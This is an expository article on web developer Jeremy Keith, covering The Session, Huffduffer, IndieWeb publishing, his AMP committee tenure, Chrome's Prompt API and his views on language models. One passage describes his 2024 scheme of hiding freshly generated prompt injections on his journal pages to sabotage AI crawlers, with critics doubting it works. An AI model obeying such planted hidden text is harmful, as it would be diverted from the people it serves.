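In *Two decades of thesession.org*, Keith (2021) says he more or less adopted Wikipedia's model for editing the site, except that only the person who submitted a setting can change it. Any member can correct the track listing of an album or the details of a session, and anyone can comment. He admits that this is risky but says that after twenty years it works nicely. Members don't delete a session that has stopped meeting. On The Session's help page, Keith tells them to clear its days from the schedule and leave a comment, because information about a defunct session is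 more useful than none.

He rebuilt the site in 2012, changing its design and code and adding many features. He told Creative Bloq that he looked at which parts had held up over more than ten years, then asked whether each new technology would still work in another ten. He built the new version using progressive enhancement, starting from HTML links and forms. The layout had stretched to fit the window since the earliest version, so making it responsive required less change than it did for most sites of that age. The site had not had a comparable overhaul by 2021, though Keith has since adjusted the code to improve accessibility.

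The Session is a huge archive of sheet music, which is slightly odd for a tradition in which people learn by ear. The researcher Steve Benford, whose work Keith has linked to, noticed that Irish musicians happily use sites like it to build a common repertoire, but that etiquette still favours playing by ear when they play together in a session. Keith calls himself the site's caretaker, and its members sometimes buy him a pint when he turns up at a session abroad.

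### Huffduffer and the device lab

Keith built Huffduffer in 2008 for people who find a single talk or interview online and want to hear it later in their podcast app. A podcast is essentially a list of audio files that the app checks for new entries, and Huffduffer lets listeners make their own from files anywhere on the web.

The listener saves a bookmarklet, a browser bookmark that runs a small script. When they click it on a page with a recording, the script searches the HTML for the audio file's address. They can add tags, such as "history" or "music", and Huffduffer puts the file in their podcast. It also makes a separate podcast for every tag, so people can follow a subject as well as a person.

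It doesn't always work. *Six uses for Huffduffer* describes podcast players that hide the file's address behind JavaScript, which leaves the listener digging through the page's source code. The cure is an ordinary link to the MP3. For podcasters who don't want a visible one, Keith, in *Huffduffing for podcasters*, suggests a line in the part of the page that visitors don't see:

```html
<link rel="enclosure" href="/path/to/file.mp3">
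```

Developers need to test websites on many phones and tablets, but few can afford to buy them all. In 2012 Clearleft set up an open device lab at its office, collecting devices with help from friends and other companies and letting anyone use them for free. Clearleft describes the lab as the first of its kind in the world. Two years later it lent the building to codebar, a group that runs free evening programming lessons, for the group's first three Brighton sessions. Keith coached there, and Clearleft hired two developers it had met through codebar.

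## His blog and his public positions, from web standards to AI

Keith writes about all of these projects on adactio.com, which he has run since at least 2001, when The Session moved from it to its own address. He sorts his posts into four streams, and on 13 June 2026 his home page listed 3,248 journal entries, 10,849 links, 87 articles and 8,138 notes. The journal is the main blog, and ooh.directory's *Adactio* lists it at roughly two posts a week. Each link points to someone else's page, usually with a quotation or a line of comment. The articles include transcripts of his talks, and the notes are a sentence or two long, like what most people post straight to social media. Links make up nearly half of the total, so the site is as much a record of his reading as a place for his opinions.

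Keith's reasons for keeping up his blog are fairly modest. He calls blogging the greatest procrastination tool there is, because you end up with something published. He also enjoys arguments that run from one blog to another. When the writers Robin Sloan and Baldur Bjarnason disagreed about AI on their own sites in early 2025, Keith said in his post *Reason* how great it was to see. He also wants the originals of his posts on a site he controls. He has written that social networks are "all just syndication endpoints to me", meaning places that receive copies.

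### How a note travels

Publishing this way is the main idea of the IndieWeb, a community whose members publish on their own websites and connect those sites through open formats. In December 2020, for example, Keith wrote "One of these blurbs is not like the others" in a note about short biographies, including his own, that Google's AMP project had published.

Keith publishes notes like this on adactio.com first, where each gets a permanent address, and his site then sends copies to social networks. The IndieWeb community calls this POSSE, for "publish on your own site, syndicate elsewhere". Readers can reply from their own websites, as the owner of boffosocko.com did in *Replied to a post by Jeremy Keith*, asking why he hadn't simply refused to serve.

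Keith's site learns of such a reply through a webmention. Ott (2026), in *Lazy and Prompt*, describes webmentions as a way to notify other websites when you link to them. A page that accepts them contains a line like this:

```html
<link rel="webmention" href="/webmention">
```

The replier's software reads that line and sends the addresses of the reply and the original note to the location it gives. The receiving server fetches the reply, checks that it links to the note, and displays it underneath. Without the check, spammers could fill the page with replies that don't exist.

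Mastodon, a social network made up of many connected servers, doesn't send webmentions itself, so a go-between service watches the copy of the post there, collects the replies, likes and shares, and sends a webmention for each. Under *Unsaid*, a post from November 2024, Keith's site shows 81 shares, 83 likes and more than a dozen replies, including one from a reader who asked whether he had made the blog unreadable on purpose. Keith keeps the conversation even if the network shuts down, though people who reply on Mastodon may not realise that their words will also appear on adactio.com.

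In his talk *The Building Blocks of the Indie Web*, Keith argued that people can have the benefits of social networks and still own what they publish. In Brighton he has organised IndieWebCamp weekends and Homebrew Website Club evenings, where people meet to work on their own sites.

### The task force that started in a pub

Anyone can build webmentions into a site because no company owns the format. Keith wanted the same for browser scripting twenty years ago. In 2008, he recalled on the Web Standards Project's *DOM Scripting Task Force* page that some front-end developers had met in a London pub after the 2005 @media conference to discuss JavaScript's bad reputation. The project launched the task force in July 2005, led by Keith and Dori Smith, another scripting specialist.

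In its announcement, the Web Standards Project (2005) called behaviour the shortest of a web page's three legs, although the DOM had been a published standard for seven years. The task force wanted to reach developers who followed standards but avoided scripting, and experienced scripters who ignored standards and accessibility. It planned to give both groups example scripts that worked in every browser. Keith's first book, published the same year, served much the same purpose.

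The Web Standards Project closed in March 2013 with a post called "Our Work Here is Done". Keith next argued with Google about pages that worked in any browser but depended on one company.

### Eight months on the AMP committee

Google launched Accelerated Mobile Pages (AMP) in 2015 to make articles load faster on phones. A publisher builds a version of each article from a restricted set of components. A validator checks the page against AMP's rules, and Google stores a copy on its own servers, in the AMP cache. When someone taps the article in Google's search results, Google can deliver its copy almost instantly.

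Keith liked the idea of AMP at first. He turned against it because Google favoured AMP pages in search, so publishers who wanted a good position had to build them. He called this blackmail in a response displayed under *Snarking on the Internet*, a post by the developer Terence Eden. He also admitted that he had only complained about AMP on his own website, whereas Eden had tried to change AMP by joining its advisory committee.

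Until the end of 2018, a single Google engineer had the final say over AMP. A new structure then added committees with members from outside the company, and in 2019 Google moved the project to the OpenJS Foundation, a non-profit that supports JavaScript projects. The digital rights group EFF (2020) cautiously welcomed the move. Keith applied to join one of these committees, and in December 2020 AMP (2020) introduced him as one of nine new members. Most of the other members' biographies were enthusiastic, but his described him as concerned that Google's search engine was giving AMP an unfair advantage. Eden, who had inspired him to apply, resigned that month.

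Keith resigned from the AMP advisory committee in August 2021. In *Resigning from the AMP advisory committee*, he explained that people used the name AMP for three different things: the components, the validation rules and the cache. Only the components could count as open source, though full-time Google employees made most of the contributions to them. Google controlled the validation rules and the cache. He had hoped this was a marketing problem that the committee could fix by describing AMP more clearly, but he came to think that the vague name hid how much of AMP was proprietary.

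He also disliked the meetings, where, he wrote, Google's representatives treated AMP as a Google product and wanted feedback on it. He considered this unpaid work for a very profitable company. During his term, a group of American states sued Google for anti-competitive conduct, partly over AMP, and the committee was told not to discuss the case. Keith worried that Google's lawyers might still point to the committee as proof of AMP's independence. He had only praise for the foundation's staff.

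The OpenJS Foundation published an update three days later, which WP Tavern's *Jeremy Keith Resigns from AMP Advisory Committee* interpreted as a reaction to his departure. The update didn't mention him. The foundation's director, Robin Ginn, wrote that it would take over the servers that deliver AMP's JavaScript, and that Microsoft also ran a large AMP cache. She argued that companies build commercial products on open source all the time, and gave Linux as an example.

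This answers part of Keith's complaint. But Ginn noted that pages from Google's cache would still load the JavaScript from that cache, so the new servers made no difference to people arriving from a Google search. She didn't say who sets the validation rules. In October a member of AMP's technical steering committee resigned too, and explained why in *Abandoning AMP* (2021).

By then Google had begun to let ordinary pages into the search positions it had reserved for AMP, a change that *The End of AMP* welcomed as a win for publishers. That removed the unfair advantage Keith had objected to, but he remained suspicious of the company. After asking Google's staff a pointed question at Chrome Dev Summit, he wrote that he wasn't sure Chrome could be considered a user agent, the technical term for software that acts on its user's behalf. He thought Google's search, advertising and browser businesses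 would be better as separate companies.

### The Prompt API

In May 2026 Google gave him another reason to say so. Version 148 of Chrome included the Prompt API, which lets the JavaScript on a web page send instructions to a large language model (LLM), an AI system trained on very large amounts of text to produce text and code. The browser supplies the model and runs it on the visitor's own computer. A script could use it to suggest a title for a long comment:

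```js
if ('LanguageModel' in window) {
  const session = await LanguageModel.create();
  const title = await session.prompt('Suggest a title: ' + comment.value);
}
```

The first line checks whether the browser has the feature, so visitors without it can still write comments. The API also accepts images and audio, and a developer can restrict the model's output to a fixed format.

Bogadi (2026) set out Google's case in *Intent to Ship*. If each website sent its own model to the browser, visitors would have to download and store all of them, whereas every site can share a built-in model. Developers would also find a built-in model easier to use, and Google would learn from their experience how to improve it. Microsoft had helped design the API and was putting it in its Edge browser with a different model. Google had told the web's technical reviewers that its model had no access to the user's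 local data (W3C TAG, *Prompt API*, 2025).

Bogadi listed Mozilla, which makes Firefox, as opposed to the API. Apple hadn't taken a position then, but Ott reported in May that Apple was against it too. He added that Chrome had downloaded the 4 GB model without permission, and that developers had to accept a Google usage policy before using the API. Jake Archibald, who now works at Mozilla, objected to that policy.

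At CSS Day in June, Google's staff invited developers to write on sticky notes what was missing from the web. Keith used several notes to ask why anyone should tell Google if it just shipped what it wanted. Two days later, in *A tale of two browsers*, he praised Apple for a version of Safari with 525 fixes and said "shame on the Chrome team". He conceded that the people collecting the notes weren't the ones who had shipped the API. He wrote that they had spent years earning developers' trust, and that their colleagues had now thrown much of it away.

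Keith went too far in claiming that developers had given no positive signals. Google had held hackathons, and Chrome for Developers' *An experimental polyfill for the Prompt API* (2026) mentions enthusiasm among developers who tried the API early. But Google also overstated the response when it summarised it as "strongly positive", since these developers had chosen to take part, and Ott found that Google's public request for interest had drawn two responses in seven months.

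Keith's argument about the process is stronger. One of the engineers who approved the API argued that its risks were worth taking and that Google could learn from them after release. That is reasonable for an app, but websites come to depend on whatever browsers support. Browser makers then find it very hard to remove features such as the `font` tag, which they still have to support.

### Quotation marks around "AI"

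Keith makes a point of saying "large language models" rather than "AI". In July 2023, he explained his dislike of the term "AI" to the Design Business Association, a trade body, in Brighton. In *"Web3" and "AI"*, Keith (2023) argued that people used the term for both a computer as intelligent as a person and programs like ChatGPT. He put the first in the same class as faster-than-light travel, and preferred to call the second "applied statistics", a phrase from the writer Ted Chiang. He thought the shared name let companies use excitement about the first to sell the second. He also called the programs advanced autocomplete, which he didn't mean as an insult because autocomplete is complicated underneath.

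He told the designers that these tools were good at turning one format into another, such as speech into a transcript, and might get them past a blank page. But he wouldn't publish the output, and he didn't expect the tools to help define the problem, which he considers the hard part of design. He warned them never to make a decision out of fear of being left behind. The association's chair, Warren Hutchinson, gave agencies the opposite advice, saying they would be left behind unless they got to grips with the technology, according to DBA's *AI, Web3 and the design sector*.

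Much of the talk has dated. Keith said that models did a pretty good job of translating a programmer's plain English into code, line by line, but that a knowledgeable programmer had to check for errors. By late 2026 developers were handing whole jobs to agents, models that plan and carry out many steps by themselves, and the agents often finished work that would take a skilled person a day or more. "Applied statistics" still describes how a model picks its next word, but not what models can now do, and the comparison with faster-than-light travel now looks much weaker. Keith also praised Apple for avoiding the term AI, which he thought would protect it in the coming crash, but a year later Apple named its features Apple Intelligence. In 2025 he wrote that he could smell a bubble about to burst, but it hadn't burst by the end of 2026.

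### Training data and crawlers

Keith's main objection to AI models, however good they are, is that companies trained them on other people's work without asking. In *Crawlers*, he quotes the editor Neil Clarke's view that such training should be "strictly opt-in".

In 2024 Keith announced in *Wallfacing* that he was trying to sabotage AI bots by hiding three pieces of text on every page of his journal. They were meant as prompt injections, which are instructions planted where a language model will read them and perhaps obey. His server wrote new ones each time a page loaded, and he hid them from screen readers so that blind visitors wouldn't hear them. He also used a robots.txt file to tell crawlers to stay away, so he felt that any bot that took in the text deserved it.

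Keith gave no evidence that the traps worked. A few odd sentences are unlikely to affect a model trained on much of the web, though they might confuse a chatbot that opens the page to answer a question. The developer Manton Reece thought that sabotaging crawled data went too far and might make a mess of the open web. He wrote that AI companies weren't going away, so people should push them in the right direction. Keith answered this with "Bollocks". In his reply, *Dark forest of the web* (2024), Reece agreed that no technology was inevitable, but wrote that it might be enough to stop low-quality AI output from spreading, without blocking every AI bot.

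That November Keith went to UX Brighton, a conference about AI. He thought the talks were very good, but wrote in *Unsaid* that no speaker mentioned where the training data came from or how much energy the models used. When speakers discussed ethics, they considered how designers might use the tools but never whether they should. He would have settled for one minute on these subjects in a single talk. One reader replied that nobody was ever going to raise them, because the conference's website had promised to ease people's concerns about AI.

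He has since softened a little about energy. In *Changing*, written that winter, he credited the data scientist Hannah Ritchie with making him reconsider, because efficiency gains might offset some of the growth in demand. He said his opinion on training data had only hardened.

By April 2025 he was also angry about the crawlers themselves. *Denial* collects reports from people who run public-interest websites. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, described unprecedented traffic from bots that gather training data. Drew DeVault of SourceHut, a site that hosts programmers' code, was spending between a fifth and all of his working week fending off the bots, and said they ignored robots.txt. Keith had seen the same on The Session. He called it a denial-of-service attack, which overwhelms a site with requests, and told ChatGPT users that they were part of the problem. EFF has also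 described a sharp rise in automated traffic, which site operators mostly blame on AI companies.

Simon Willison, a developer who writes about language models and uses them heavily, agreed about the crawling. On 7 April he wrote that there was no excuse for crawling Wikipedia, where bots accounted for 65% of the most expensive traffic, because Wikipedia offers its content as bulk downloads. But he criticised the people running crawlers, not their customers. Another blogger, Ben Werdmuller, commenting on *Denial* the next day, blamed the companies' behaviour rather than the technology. Reece, in *AI crawling reprise* (2025), objected to treating all AI tools alike, since some companies' crawlers might behave well. He has a point, but few customers have any way to find out which ones do.

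### Why he doesn't use them

In 2023 Keith said he might use a language model at the start of a project, but by 2025 he refused to use one at all. *Uses* makes clear that he doesn't think they are useless. He expects them to be good for prototypes and tedious conversions, and says he'll be first in line for a model trained only on work whose creators agreed. He criticizes people who justify using today's models by saying that tomorrow's will be more ethical, comparing this to driving a gas-guzzling SUV because you plan to buy an electric car.

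Many developers regard programming as the exception because so much of the training code is open source. Sloan considers the question basically settled. Keith replied in *Codewashing* that a model can follow a programmer's instructions only because it has also learned from books and other writing. Sloan concedes that a model trained on code alone would be far less useful.

Some of Keith's technical claims are weaker. In *Tools* he argues that users can't control a model's temperature, the setting for how readily it picks less likely words. But many services let developers set it, and anyone who runs an open model can too. His claim does hold for the Prompt API, because Google left that setting out of the first release for websites.

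His more recent posts are about what programmers lose. In *Magic* he compares AI coding tools to npm, the service developers use to download other people's JavaScript, because both fill a project with code that nobody on the team has read. He accepts that this can make commercial sense. But he has looked after adactio.com and The Session for decades, and in his experience developers save time at the start only to spend it later on maintenance.

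*Feedback* applies a similar argument to agents. Developers write a full specification and let the agents carry it out, much as software teams worked before they learned to build a little, see what happened and adjust. Keith agrees that this is less wasteful now that execution takes little effort, but doubts that it makes sense "to outsource learning". Developers can still learn by testing what the agents build and changing the specification, but they learn less about the code, which is the part Keith enjoys.
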